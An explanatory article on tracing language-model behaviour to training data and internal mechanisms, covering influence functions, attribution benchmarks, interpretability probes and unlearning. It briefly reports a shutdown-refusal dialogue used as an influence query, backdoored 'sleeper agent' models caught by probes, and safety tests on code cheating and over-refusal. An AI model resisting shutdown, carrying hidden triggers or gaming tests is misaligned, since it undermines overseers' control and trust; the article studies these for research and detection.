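# Tracing a model's behaviour to its origin: interpretability for knowledge changes and unlearning

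## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its origin?

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Engineers choose its training data and procedure, but they write almost none of its behaviour by hand. Tracing a behaviour to its origin means finding what in the model's history or present inner workings accounts for it. This draws on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and on training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output or trait.

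A small fault in Google's Gemini models illustrates the problem. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The answer was right, but the model's reasoning, reproduced in the post, treated news reports from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026, the model generated speculation about a miscalibrated clock and a testing mode. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind calls this date confusion and traced it largely to the teacher model, whose answers served as training examples.

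"Where does this come from?" can mean three things here.

- **Which data taught it?** According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pretraining data ended in 2024, so a lack of text about later years is an obvious suspect. Example answers that voice the same doubt are another.
- **Which stage of training fixed it?** The habit might have been there from the start, or a late round of training might have put it in.
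- **Which part of the network produces it now?** Something in the model's computation turns a document dated 2026 into an expression of disbelief.

Answering one question may not answer the others. An engineer could find the internal signal behind the doubt and switch it off without learning which texts produced it.

### Training stages and the parts of a network

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each next token in the text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same method to example prompts and answers that people or a teacher model wrote. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better-rated answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers,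 a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

The training stages differ greatly in size. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model with public training data, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text, 34 billion from a middle stage, and 1.6 billion, or about one token in 2,900, for SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning together.

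The size of a training stage is a poor guide to how much it affects behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. The two kinds of model scored similarly on tests of refusing harmless requests, giving unsafe answers, cheating on programming tasks and making choices in alignment dilemmas, so the later stages seem to add little to these traits. The interpretability team had expected otherwise, and it warns against extending the result to other model families or future Gemini versions. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, since every model had both.

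The question about the network needs some anatomy. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from those weights while it processes a particular input. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position and often retrieves facts. If one leaves out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it,

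$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and each term is what one module wrote. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can single out one module's contribution, or take it away and see what happens.

### Origin as a counterfactual

The best available definition of "origin" also depends on removing something and observing the result. A candidate is a cause of the behaviour if removing it, while leaving everything else alone, changes the behaviour. Testing a training stage this way means stopping before it, as with the SFT-only Gemini models, and testing a part of the network means altering that part's activations. Testing data means counterfactual retraining, which is training again with some data removed or replaced.

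*MAGIC* (2025), a paper on data attribution, formally defines what it means to trace behaviour to training data. Let $w$ record which of $n$ possible examples go into training. A learning algorithm $A$ turns that choice into a model, and a measurement $\phi$ turns the model into a number, such as the probability of a certain answer. Together they give a function $f(w) = \phi(A(w))$, and the effect of one example is the difference in $f$ with and without it. Attribution methods construct a function $\hat f$ meant to predict $f$ without running the training.

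This definition can miss causes that are redundant. If fifty documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them will probably change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from those documents. Google DeepMind notes that methods that simulate the removal of a few examples work badly when any large enough portion of the data would produce the behaviour. The same problem arises inside the network. Barez and colleagues warn that if a researcher deletes some information from the activations and the output stays the same, the model may still have been using that information, because a redundant copy can replace it. A change after removal is therefore good evidence of a cause, but the lack of a change is much weaker evidence that there was none.

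Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some methods search for training texts that resemble the output. OLMoTrace, a search system that Liu and colleagues built, does this within seconds. When OLMo produced a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, the system displayed training documents that contain the same string of words. Its developers caution against treating such documents as causes of the output.

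A retraining experiment supports them. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. They collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages, although the deleted copies had looked like the source. Some of these passages had near-duplicates or shorter fragments that remained in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on a smaller OLMo model, notes that many memorised passages are software licences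 and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions.

Texts that plainly state a fact can also matter less than texts that do not. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave a finished 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a single sentence and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. Wikipedia sentences that state the fact raised the probability by 0.52% on average, while sentences that their own method had ranked as influential raised it by 0.90%. Some high-ranking texts look odd. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but when they searched the training corpus for the source of that answer, the top result was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name. However,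 an extra step at the end of training measures what a text would add now, which may differ from what it added during the original training.

Similarity search can still be useful, provided that its users know it doesn't measure causal influence. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) treats similarity and causal influence as separate criteria. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a tool that retrieves, under the label "Similarity not causation", training texts that the model represents similarly to its output. The choice of method also affects the results. In a comparison of 12 methods on 7 models, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports only partial agreement between methods based on gradients, on internal states and on shared words.

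### Four tools for looking inside

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe on "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately planted harmful behaviour. Such a model might behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. To build the probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its activations once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". The difference between the average activations for the two answers gave them a direction in activation space. Scores along that direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99 times in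 100. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

The *logit lens* applies a model's output layer to a middle layer's activations to get predicted tokens. It computes $W_U h_\ell$, where $h_\ell$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally converts the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For example, if a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, the lens might show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rising to first place by the last layer. The method assumes that middle layers hold information in the same format as the final layer, which may not be true.

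*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with those from another. For example, one prompt might ask for the capital of France and another for the capital of Italy. The researcher saves an activation from the French run and inserts it at the same place in the Italian run. If the answer switches from Rome to Paris, that place carries information the model uses to answer. Patching also works between two models that read the same input. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) insert activations from a model that never saw a fact into one that learned it, and base an unlearning score on the resulting drop in the fact's probability.

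A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a large set. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts, and they hoped latents would be easier to interpret. They name a latent by looking at the texts that make it active. They might find a latent for "confessing previous faults" in a fine-tuned model and none like it in the original. Training these networks takes effort, so it helps to have ready-made collections such as Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the Gemma family of models.

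Of these tools, only activation patching intervenes in the computation. The others show what can be decoded from the activations, which may include information that no later layer uses. Finding the "confessing" latent does not prove that the fine-tuned model uses it, or that the original model had no way to confess. A powerful enough probe can even find a pattern in noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels.

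Observation can lead to a causal test if the researcher then alters what the tool found. Given a probe direction $w$, one can delete it from an activation $h$,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and check whether the behaviour changes. Some jobs do not need this step. An alarm for sleeper agents only has to go off at the right time. A claim about which part of the network produces a behaviour does need it.

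### Unlearning and the retain-only model

People often trace a behaviour to its origin because they want to remove it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen data. In the notation of *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), the training set $\mathcal{D}$ splits into a forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$, the data whose effect should disappear, and a retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$, everything else. Exact unlearning reruns the original learning algorithm on $\mathcal{D}_r$ alone to produce the retain-only model. Approximate unlearning starts from the full model and tries to get close to the retain-only model without retraining from scratch, usually by training against the forget set while trying to preserve performance on the retain set.

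The retain-only model is the same counterfactual that data attribution uses. The forget set's contribution is defined as the difference between the full model and the retain-only model, and unlearning should remove exactly that difference.

A cruder standard, such as "the model no longer gives the right answer", is too lenient because a model can decline every question about a person while the information remains in its weights, as *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out. It is also too strict because a model that never saw the data will still guess some answers correctly. The retain-only model shows how many correct guesses to expect. However, not all researchers accept matching the retain-only model as the standard, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the definition of successful unlearning as an open question. Matching that model can mean reproducing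 its particular wrong answers, which there is little reason to want in a product.

The retain-only model rarely exists for large models. Chang and colleagues note that pretraining is expensive even once, and each new deletion request would require another run. Someone would also have to find every text that belongs in the forget set, and the passages that survived deletion in the retraining experiment suggest that near-copies are easy to miss. These difficulties may partly explain why most unlearning experiments up to late 2025 used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

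### Planted facts and fictitious authors

Attribution has the same difficulty, because checking whether a method found the true source of a behaviour requires already knowing that source, and nobody does for a model trained on trillions of tokens of web text. Researchers get around this by adding material they created to the training data, so they know where the model learned it. *Train Once, Answer All* reduces the compute needed by fitting many such experiments into one pretraining run.

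Unlearning studies usually use TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the field's "de facto testbed". Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. In an early batch of 50 authors, births clustered around 1975 and book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". Such patterns come from GPT-4's training, and another model might share them and guess the answers. So the researchers set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

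They then fine-tuned two small models on all 200 authors. One of them, Llama-2-7B, scored 0.36 before this training and 0.98 after it on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is perfect. The 0.36 shows how much a model can get right about people who weren't in its training data. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 authors, and producing the retain-only model takes just one more round of fine-tuning on the rest. Because the authors appear nowhere else, that model has never been trained on the ones in the forget set.

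Maini and colleagues score an unlearned model by comparing it with the retain-only model. For each question about a forgotten author, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct one. A low ratio means the model still favours the correct answer. A statistical test then compares the two models' ratios, and a p-value below 0.05 means the unlearned model is still distinguishable from one never trained on those authors. Separate questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and world facts check whether unlearning damaged other knowledge. With two authors to forget, none of the four methods they tried raised the p-value to 0.05. Some did on larger forget sets, but those models were no longer usable.

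TOFU leaves out part of the real problem by supplying the forget set, whereas a company with a deletion request has to find the relevant texts first. It also teaches the model its facts through five passes of fine-tuning on clean question-answer pairs, while in pretraining a model learns from scattered documents that repeat and contradict one another. A method that removes knowledge of an invented author may well fail on a real one.

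## Which training examples led to a given output?

The most direct way to find the examples behind an output is leave-one-out retraining, which retrains the model with one example removed at a time. With $n$ examples, that takes $n$ training runs. An influence function estimates all $n$ results from the gradients of one trained model, which measure how fast a quantity changes with each weight. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

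### Deriving the influence function

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula as follows. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $L(\theta, z)$ the loss on a training example $z$, which for a language model is higher the less probable the model made the actual text. Suppose that training finds the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

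$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, z_i) + \epsilon\, L(\theta, z).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(\theta_\epsilon, z_i) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(\theta_\epsilon, z) = 0.$$

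Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(\theta^*, z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta^*, z).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The example's gradient shifts the weights, and the inverse Hessian scales that shift, making it large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply.

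The last step turns a change in weights into a change in the measured output $\phi$. By the chain rule one multiplies by the gradient of $\phi$, and removing the example means a step of $-1/n$:

$$\phi(\theta_{-z}) - \phi(\theta^*) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta^*, z).$$

Usually $\phi$ is the loss on a query, the text whose origin the researcher wants to trace. A positive score means the loss on that text would rise without the example, so the example made the output more likely. A negative score means the example made it less likely.

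A model with a single weight illustrates the formula. Let $\theta$ estimate the mean of 1, 2 and 9, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. Training gives $\theta^* = 4$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$. The gradient for the example 9 is $4 - 9 = -5$, so $d\theta/d\epsilon = 5$. The measured output is the estimate itself, so its gradient is 1. Removing the 9 corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/3$, which gives a predicted change of $-5/3$. The predicted estimate is therefore 2.33, whereas retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

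The prediction underestimates the change because it assumes a constant slope. The exact path here is $\theta_\epsilon = (4 + 9\epsilon)/(1 + \epsilon)$, and its slope grows from 5 at the start to 11.25 at the point of removal. The formula uses the curvature of the loss with all three numbers present. Removing the 9 removes a third of that curvature, so dividing by the remaining 2/3 instead of by 1 gives the correct change of $-2.5$.

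For a mean, the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted one. That factor is 1.5 for three numbers and 1.000001 for a million, so this particular error hardly matters when someone removes one document from a large corpus. It does matter when they remove a large share of the data at once.

### What makes this hard for language models

The Hessian is far too large. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian has about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ entries and would take up roughly 60 petabytes. The formula also needs a gradient for every training example, and each gradient is as large as the model.

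The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Engineers usually stop training a language model well before it reaches a minimum, and its loss surface has many low points. The surface also has directions in which the curvature is zero or negative, where the inverse of the Hessian does not exist or makes no sense. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal.

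Randomness in training also makes it difficult to trace an output to particular examples. Training starts from random weights and runs through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If a researcher removes one document and retrains with a new seed, most of the difference between the two models may come from the seed.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports early tests in which influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50. The quality of the estimates also depended on the network's depth and width, the training settings and the choice of test image.

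Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are good answers to a different question. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the finished ones.
- Damping holds the weights close to where they were.
- If training had not converged, the retrained model also changes simply because it trains for longer.
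- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Software solves the equation with the Hessian only approximately.

The different starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch. In most networks, the linear approximation error and the numerical error were at least ten times smaller.

What the formula does approximate well is a quantity that Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the notation of *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), and for a single example $z$, it gives the weights that minimise

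$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N} D\big(h_\theta(x_v),\, h_{\theta_0}(x_v)\big) + \epsilon\, L(\theta, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the finished model, $h_\theta(x_v)$ is the model's output on input $x_v$, and $D$ (the Bregman divergence) measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. With a negative $\epsilon$, this describes taking the finished model and making it worse on one example while changing its other outputs and its weights as little as possible.

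Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough to find influential or mislabelled examples, but it is much less informative about the effects of training history. A document that the model saw early on, and that changed how it learned from everything afterwards, might have a large effect on retraining but a small one on the PBRF. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the cause of the fragility unclear, and re-examined the procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

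### EK-FAC and gradient projection

Two families of approximations make the formula practical to compute. One approximates the Hessian. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) first replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and ignores interactions between layers. That leaves one block for each weight matrix. The gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal coming back from its output. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, so each block factors into two small matrices. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix in GPT-2 small, the full block would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two factors have about 10 million together. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, makes another pass over the training data to correct the estimated curvature along each axis.

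Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in any earlier study had 300 million. They found that EK-FAC approximated the PBRF about as accurately as the older iterative method and ran orders of magnitude faster. To save more compute, they searched only part of the training corpus and computed the training gradients once for dozens of queries.

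One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 training passages shared little with the query except short strings of words. One was a history of Anglican bishops in colonial America that contains the word "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that the model doesn't usually produce its answers by repeating a handful of texts. However, when a training passage had the key phrases in the opposite order from the query, its influence dropped to almost nothing.

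Grosse and colleagues list several limits of this study, which is now three years old. They computed influence for pretrained models only, although fine-tuning had shaped the assistant in the dialogue. They did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects they cared about, and they expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a network. They also used only the MLP weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, in a very small model with about 1.6 million weights in its MLP and attention modules, leaving out the attention weights lowered an accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 and cut scoring time by about a quarter.

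The other shortcut, gradient projection, multiplies each gradient by a suitable random matrix to get a shorter vector. The inner products between the short vectors stay close to those between the original gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues reduce the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 by 64 numbers, so a gradient with 2.4 million entries shrinks to 4,096. Researchers can store the short vectors once and reuse them for every query. TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used in their study of facts, estimates the curvature from the short vectors. GradSim, the crudest variant, ignores curvature and compares only the directions of two gradients.

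### Checking the estimates against retraining

Leave-one-out retraining can check only a few examples, and the effect of a single example easily disappears in the noise between runs. Most recent work therefore removes many examples at once and computes the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS):

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each of them missing, say, 1% of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the query.
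3. Predict the same losses by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual losses.

In symbols, with $w_i$ for the $i$-th subset, $f$ for the actual result and $\hat f$ for the prediction,

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big([\hat f(w_i)]_i,\; [f(w_i)]_i\big).$$

A score of 1 means that the method ordered the subsets perfectly, and random guesses score about 0. Because only the order counts, a method that predicts loss increases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three removals still scores 1 if the real increases are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09.

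*MAGIC*, by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, does far better on this score than earlier methods because it does without the Hessian. It fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so that training becomes an ordinary function from example weights $w$ to a finished model. Then it differentiates through the entire training run. If $s_t$ is the state of training at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the update that leads from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the chain rule gives

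$$\nabla_w f = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}.$$

The computation starts from the finished model and works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it records how much the weights of the examples in that batch affected the final output through that update. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the rest. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applies the same method to models of up to 2 billion parameters.

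With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on instructions, while EK-FAC and the projection method TRAK did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods about 0.25. Part of that gap is probably due to the test, which scores predictions about a single run with a particular seed, whereas the older methods estimate an average over seeds. MAGIC's score falls as the share of data removed grows towards 20%, for the same reason that the estimate for the mean of three numbers fell short.

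The main obstacle to using MAGIC on a real language model is compute, because each query takes three to five times as much as the original training run. Both language experiments attributed behaviour to fine-tuning data, and repeating a frontier pretraining run several times to explain one sentence is impractical. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Running the first few hundred steps normally and starting the attribution from the resulting model usually ensures this, but the examples in those steps then get no score.

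Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to share computation across many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward run can measure a weighted combination of queries, and their algorithm estimates the individual scores from a few well-chosen combinations. On a small story-writing model with 500 queries, 500 backward runs gave an average LDS of 0.995, 100 runs gave 0.55, and 50 gave 0.39. Using fewer runs lost much of the accuracy, but the method still did better than any other they could run on the same compute budget.

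A high LDS shows that a method can predict the effect of deleting random training examples, but people often use attribution for other purposes. *DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark that tests three of these: selecting good training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best at all three, and in some cases simple baselines that do not attempt attribution were good enough.

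### Searching for the text instead

The usual baseline is BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace adds exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes how OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents with BM25. It searches the training data using a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The sorting lets it look up a string the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary, which is fast even for trillions of tokens.

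A match proves that the string was in the training data, which no influence score can do, but it does not prove that the string caused the output. Exact search also misses any source that the model has reworded. In code, for example, a model can copy a function and rename its variables, and each new name breaks the match. In tests on code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

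In *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier built a benchmark called FakeWiki to test whether a method can find a source that the model has paraphrased. Three language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. The researchers then continued pretraining other models on these articles, so they know which article taught each fact. They also added "anti-documents", which cover the same topic but lack the facts needed for the answer. A search method that only recognises the topic will rank these as highly as the real source.

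Across nine models and five styles of prompting, the best text search placed the true source among its top ten results 35% of the time. Word overlap therefore usually fails to find the source, even in a small collection where every answer has a known one. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained for the task reached 52%, but it learned from pairs of answers and known sources, which do not exist for ordinary web text. FakeWiki also tests only whether a method finds the supporting document, not whether that document caused the answer.

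### Do influential examples contain what the model learned?

For years, studies of influence functions in pretraining assumed that high-scoring examples were relevant to the output. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the deleted sentences presumably made the difference there. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question came from the deleted set.

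The models were versions of GPT-2 with up to 356 million parameters, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, each question was a pair of sentences, one acceptable and one not. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the acceptable sentence minus their influence on the unacceptable one, which should isolate the construction from everything else the two sentences have in common. For the largest model, the share of the top ten that contained the construction was:

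| Construction | Acceptable / unacceptable | Questions | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words that need a negation or question | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
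| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

The results depend more on the grammatical construction than on the method. K-FAC is the best method in every row apart from BM25, but its results range from 30% to 86%. BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, but the researchers had selected those sentences by searching for the pronouns, so a word search was almost certain to find them. BM25 matched K-FAC on wh-questions and did worse on the rest.

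These figures also depend on having the unacceptable sentence to subtract, but someone tracing a real output has only the output. Ranking by the acceptable sentence alone gave similar results for "there are" and wh-questions, but found far fewer relevant sentences for reflexives and words like "anymore".

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the construction without containing it. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", since both link a later word back to the boy. For reflexives, the share of top-ranked sentences that contained the construction was clearly higher in models trained on less text, but the amount of training made little difference for the other constructions. The trend for reflexives is hard to interpret because, after 68 million tokens, the full model chose the right reflexive 58% of the time and the model that had never seen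 one did so 62% of the time, when chance is 50%. With so little training, the full model was probably just lucky on many of the questions that only it got right.

Facts were harder to trace. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about relations such as a country and its capital, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. The researchers then deleted every sentence that contained both names of a learned fact, and for less common names also the sentences with only one of them. The retrained model still got 398 of the 659 right, so the researchers could trace only the other 261 to the deleted sentences. Some of the 398 may be guesses, or facts stated under a name that the filter missed. Developers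 have the same problem when they filter out data to prevent a behaviour.

For those facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names. In a model trained on a different corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, the best figure was 35%. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. In K-FAC's results on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, for example Paris without France. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to their decision to scale all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. They also cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of much larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

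The method may pick out sentences that mention only Paris because they share a word with the query. Kowal and colleagues, whom Sindlinger and colleagues also cite, found that scores based on the loss favour generic content, and that measuring influence on an internal concept recovers the intended trait more directly. Alternatively, the model may have learned part of its answer from these sentences, for instance that Paris is a common answer to questions about cities. Counting relevant sentences cannot distinguish these explanations, because it treats a sentence without the property as a mistake even if the model learned from it. The experiment also used only one random seed per training size, and scored a sample of five million sentences plus, for each fact, the sentences about it.

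Retraining can separate them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for grammar. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to rank all training sentences by influence for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contain it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained again. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies.

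Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test questions did less harm, as did deleting 60,000 sentences that contain the phenomenon, in the five cases where there were enough of them. One of the influential sentences for a rule about reflexives in complicated sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but not the complicated structure.

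So sentences without the property can be real causes, and the percentages in the table probably understate how often influence functions find one. But the evidence is about large groups of sentences, and doesn't show that any single score is right or that the scores predict the size of the effect. The biggest drops also tended to be in phenomena the models had barely learned, where deleting data may have disturbed little more than a shallow preference for the test's wording. Dai and colleagues had to train 270 models for this check, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours, and they didn't have enough compute to do the same with larger models.

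## Can a model's internal concepts help trace a trait to its training data?

The influence functions described so far start from a particular text, such as one grammatical sentence or one stated fact. An auditor often wants to find the source of a more general trait, such as a tendency to flatter users or give dangerous advice. No single answer represents such a trait, and training examples can score highly because they resemble parts of the answer that are unrelated to the trait.

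In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on biased and conspiratorial opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a weapon and added asides about identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. An ordinary influence function gave the highest scores to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers instead measured influence on a direction inside the model, the top groups were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

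### From a sentence to a direction

Concept Influence keeps the influence-function formula and changes only the quantity whose origin it estimates:

1. Choose a direction $v$ in one layer's activations that represents the trait. It can be a probe direction or a sparse autoencoder latent. For most of their tests, Kowal and colleagues used a "persona vector", the average difference in activations between answers that show the trait and answers that do not.
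2. Collect answers from the fine-tuned model, have another language model rate them for the trait, and keep the highest-rated ones.
3. For each of these answers $x$, measure how far the activations $a_\ell(x)$ point along the direction, $f_v(x) = v^\top a_\ell(x)$, and compute the gradient of that number with respect to the weights.
4. Use this gradient in place of the gradient of the test loss:

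$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, z).$$

With this sign, a positive score means that giving training example $z$ more weight would strengthen the trait's direction. The formula still includes the answer $x$, so its wording can affect the ranking, but less directly.

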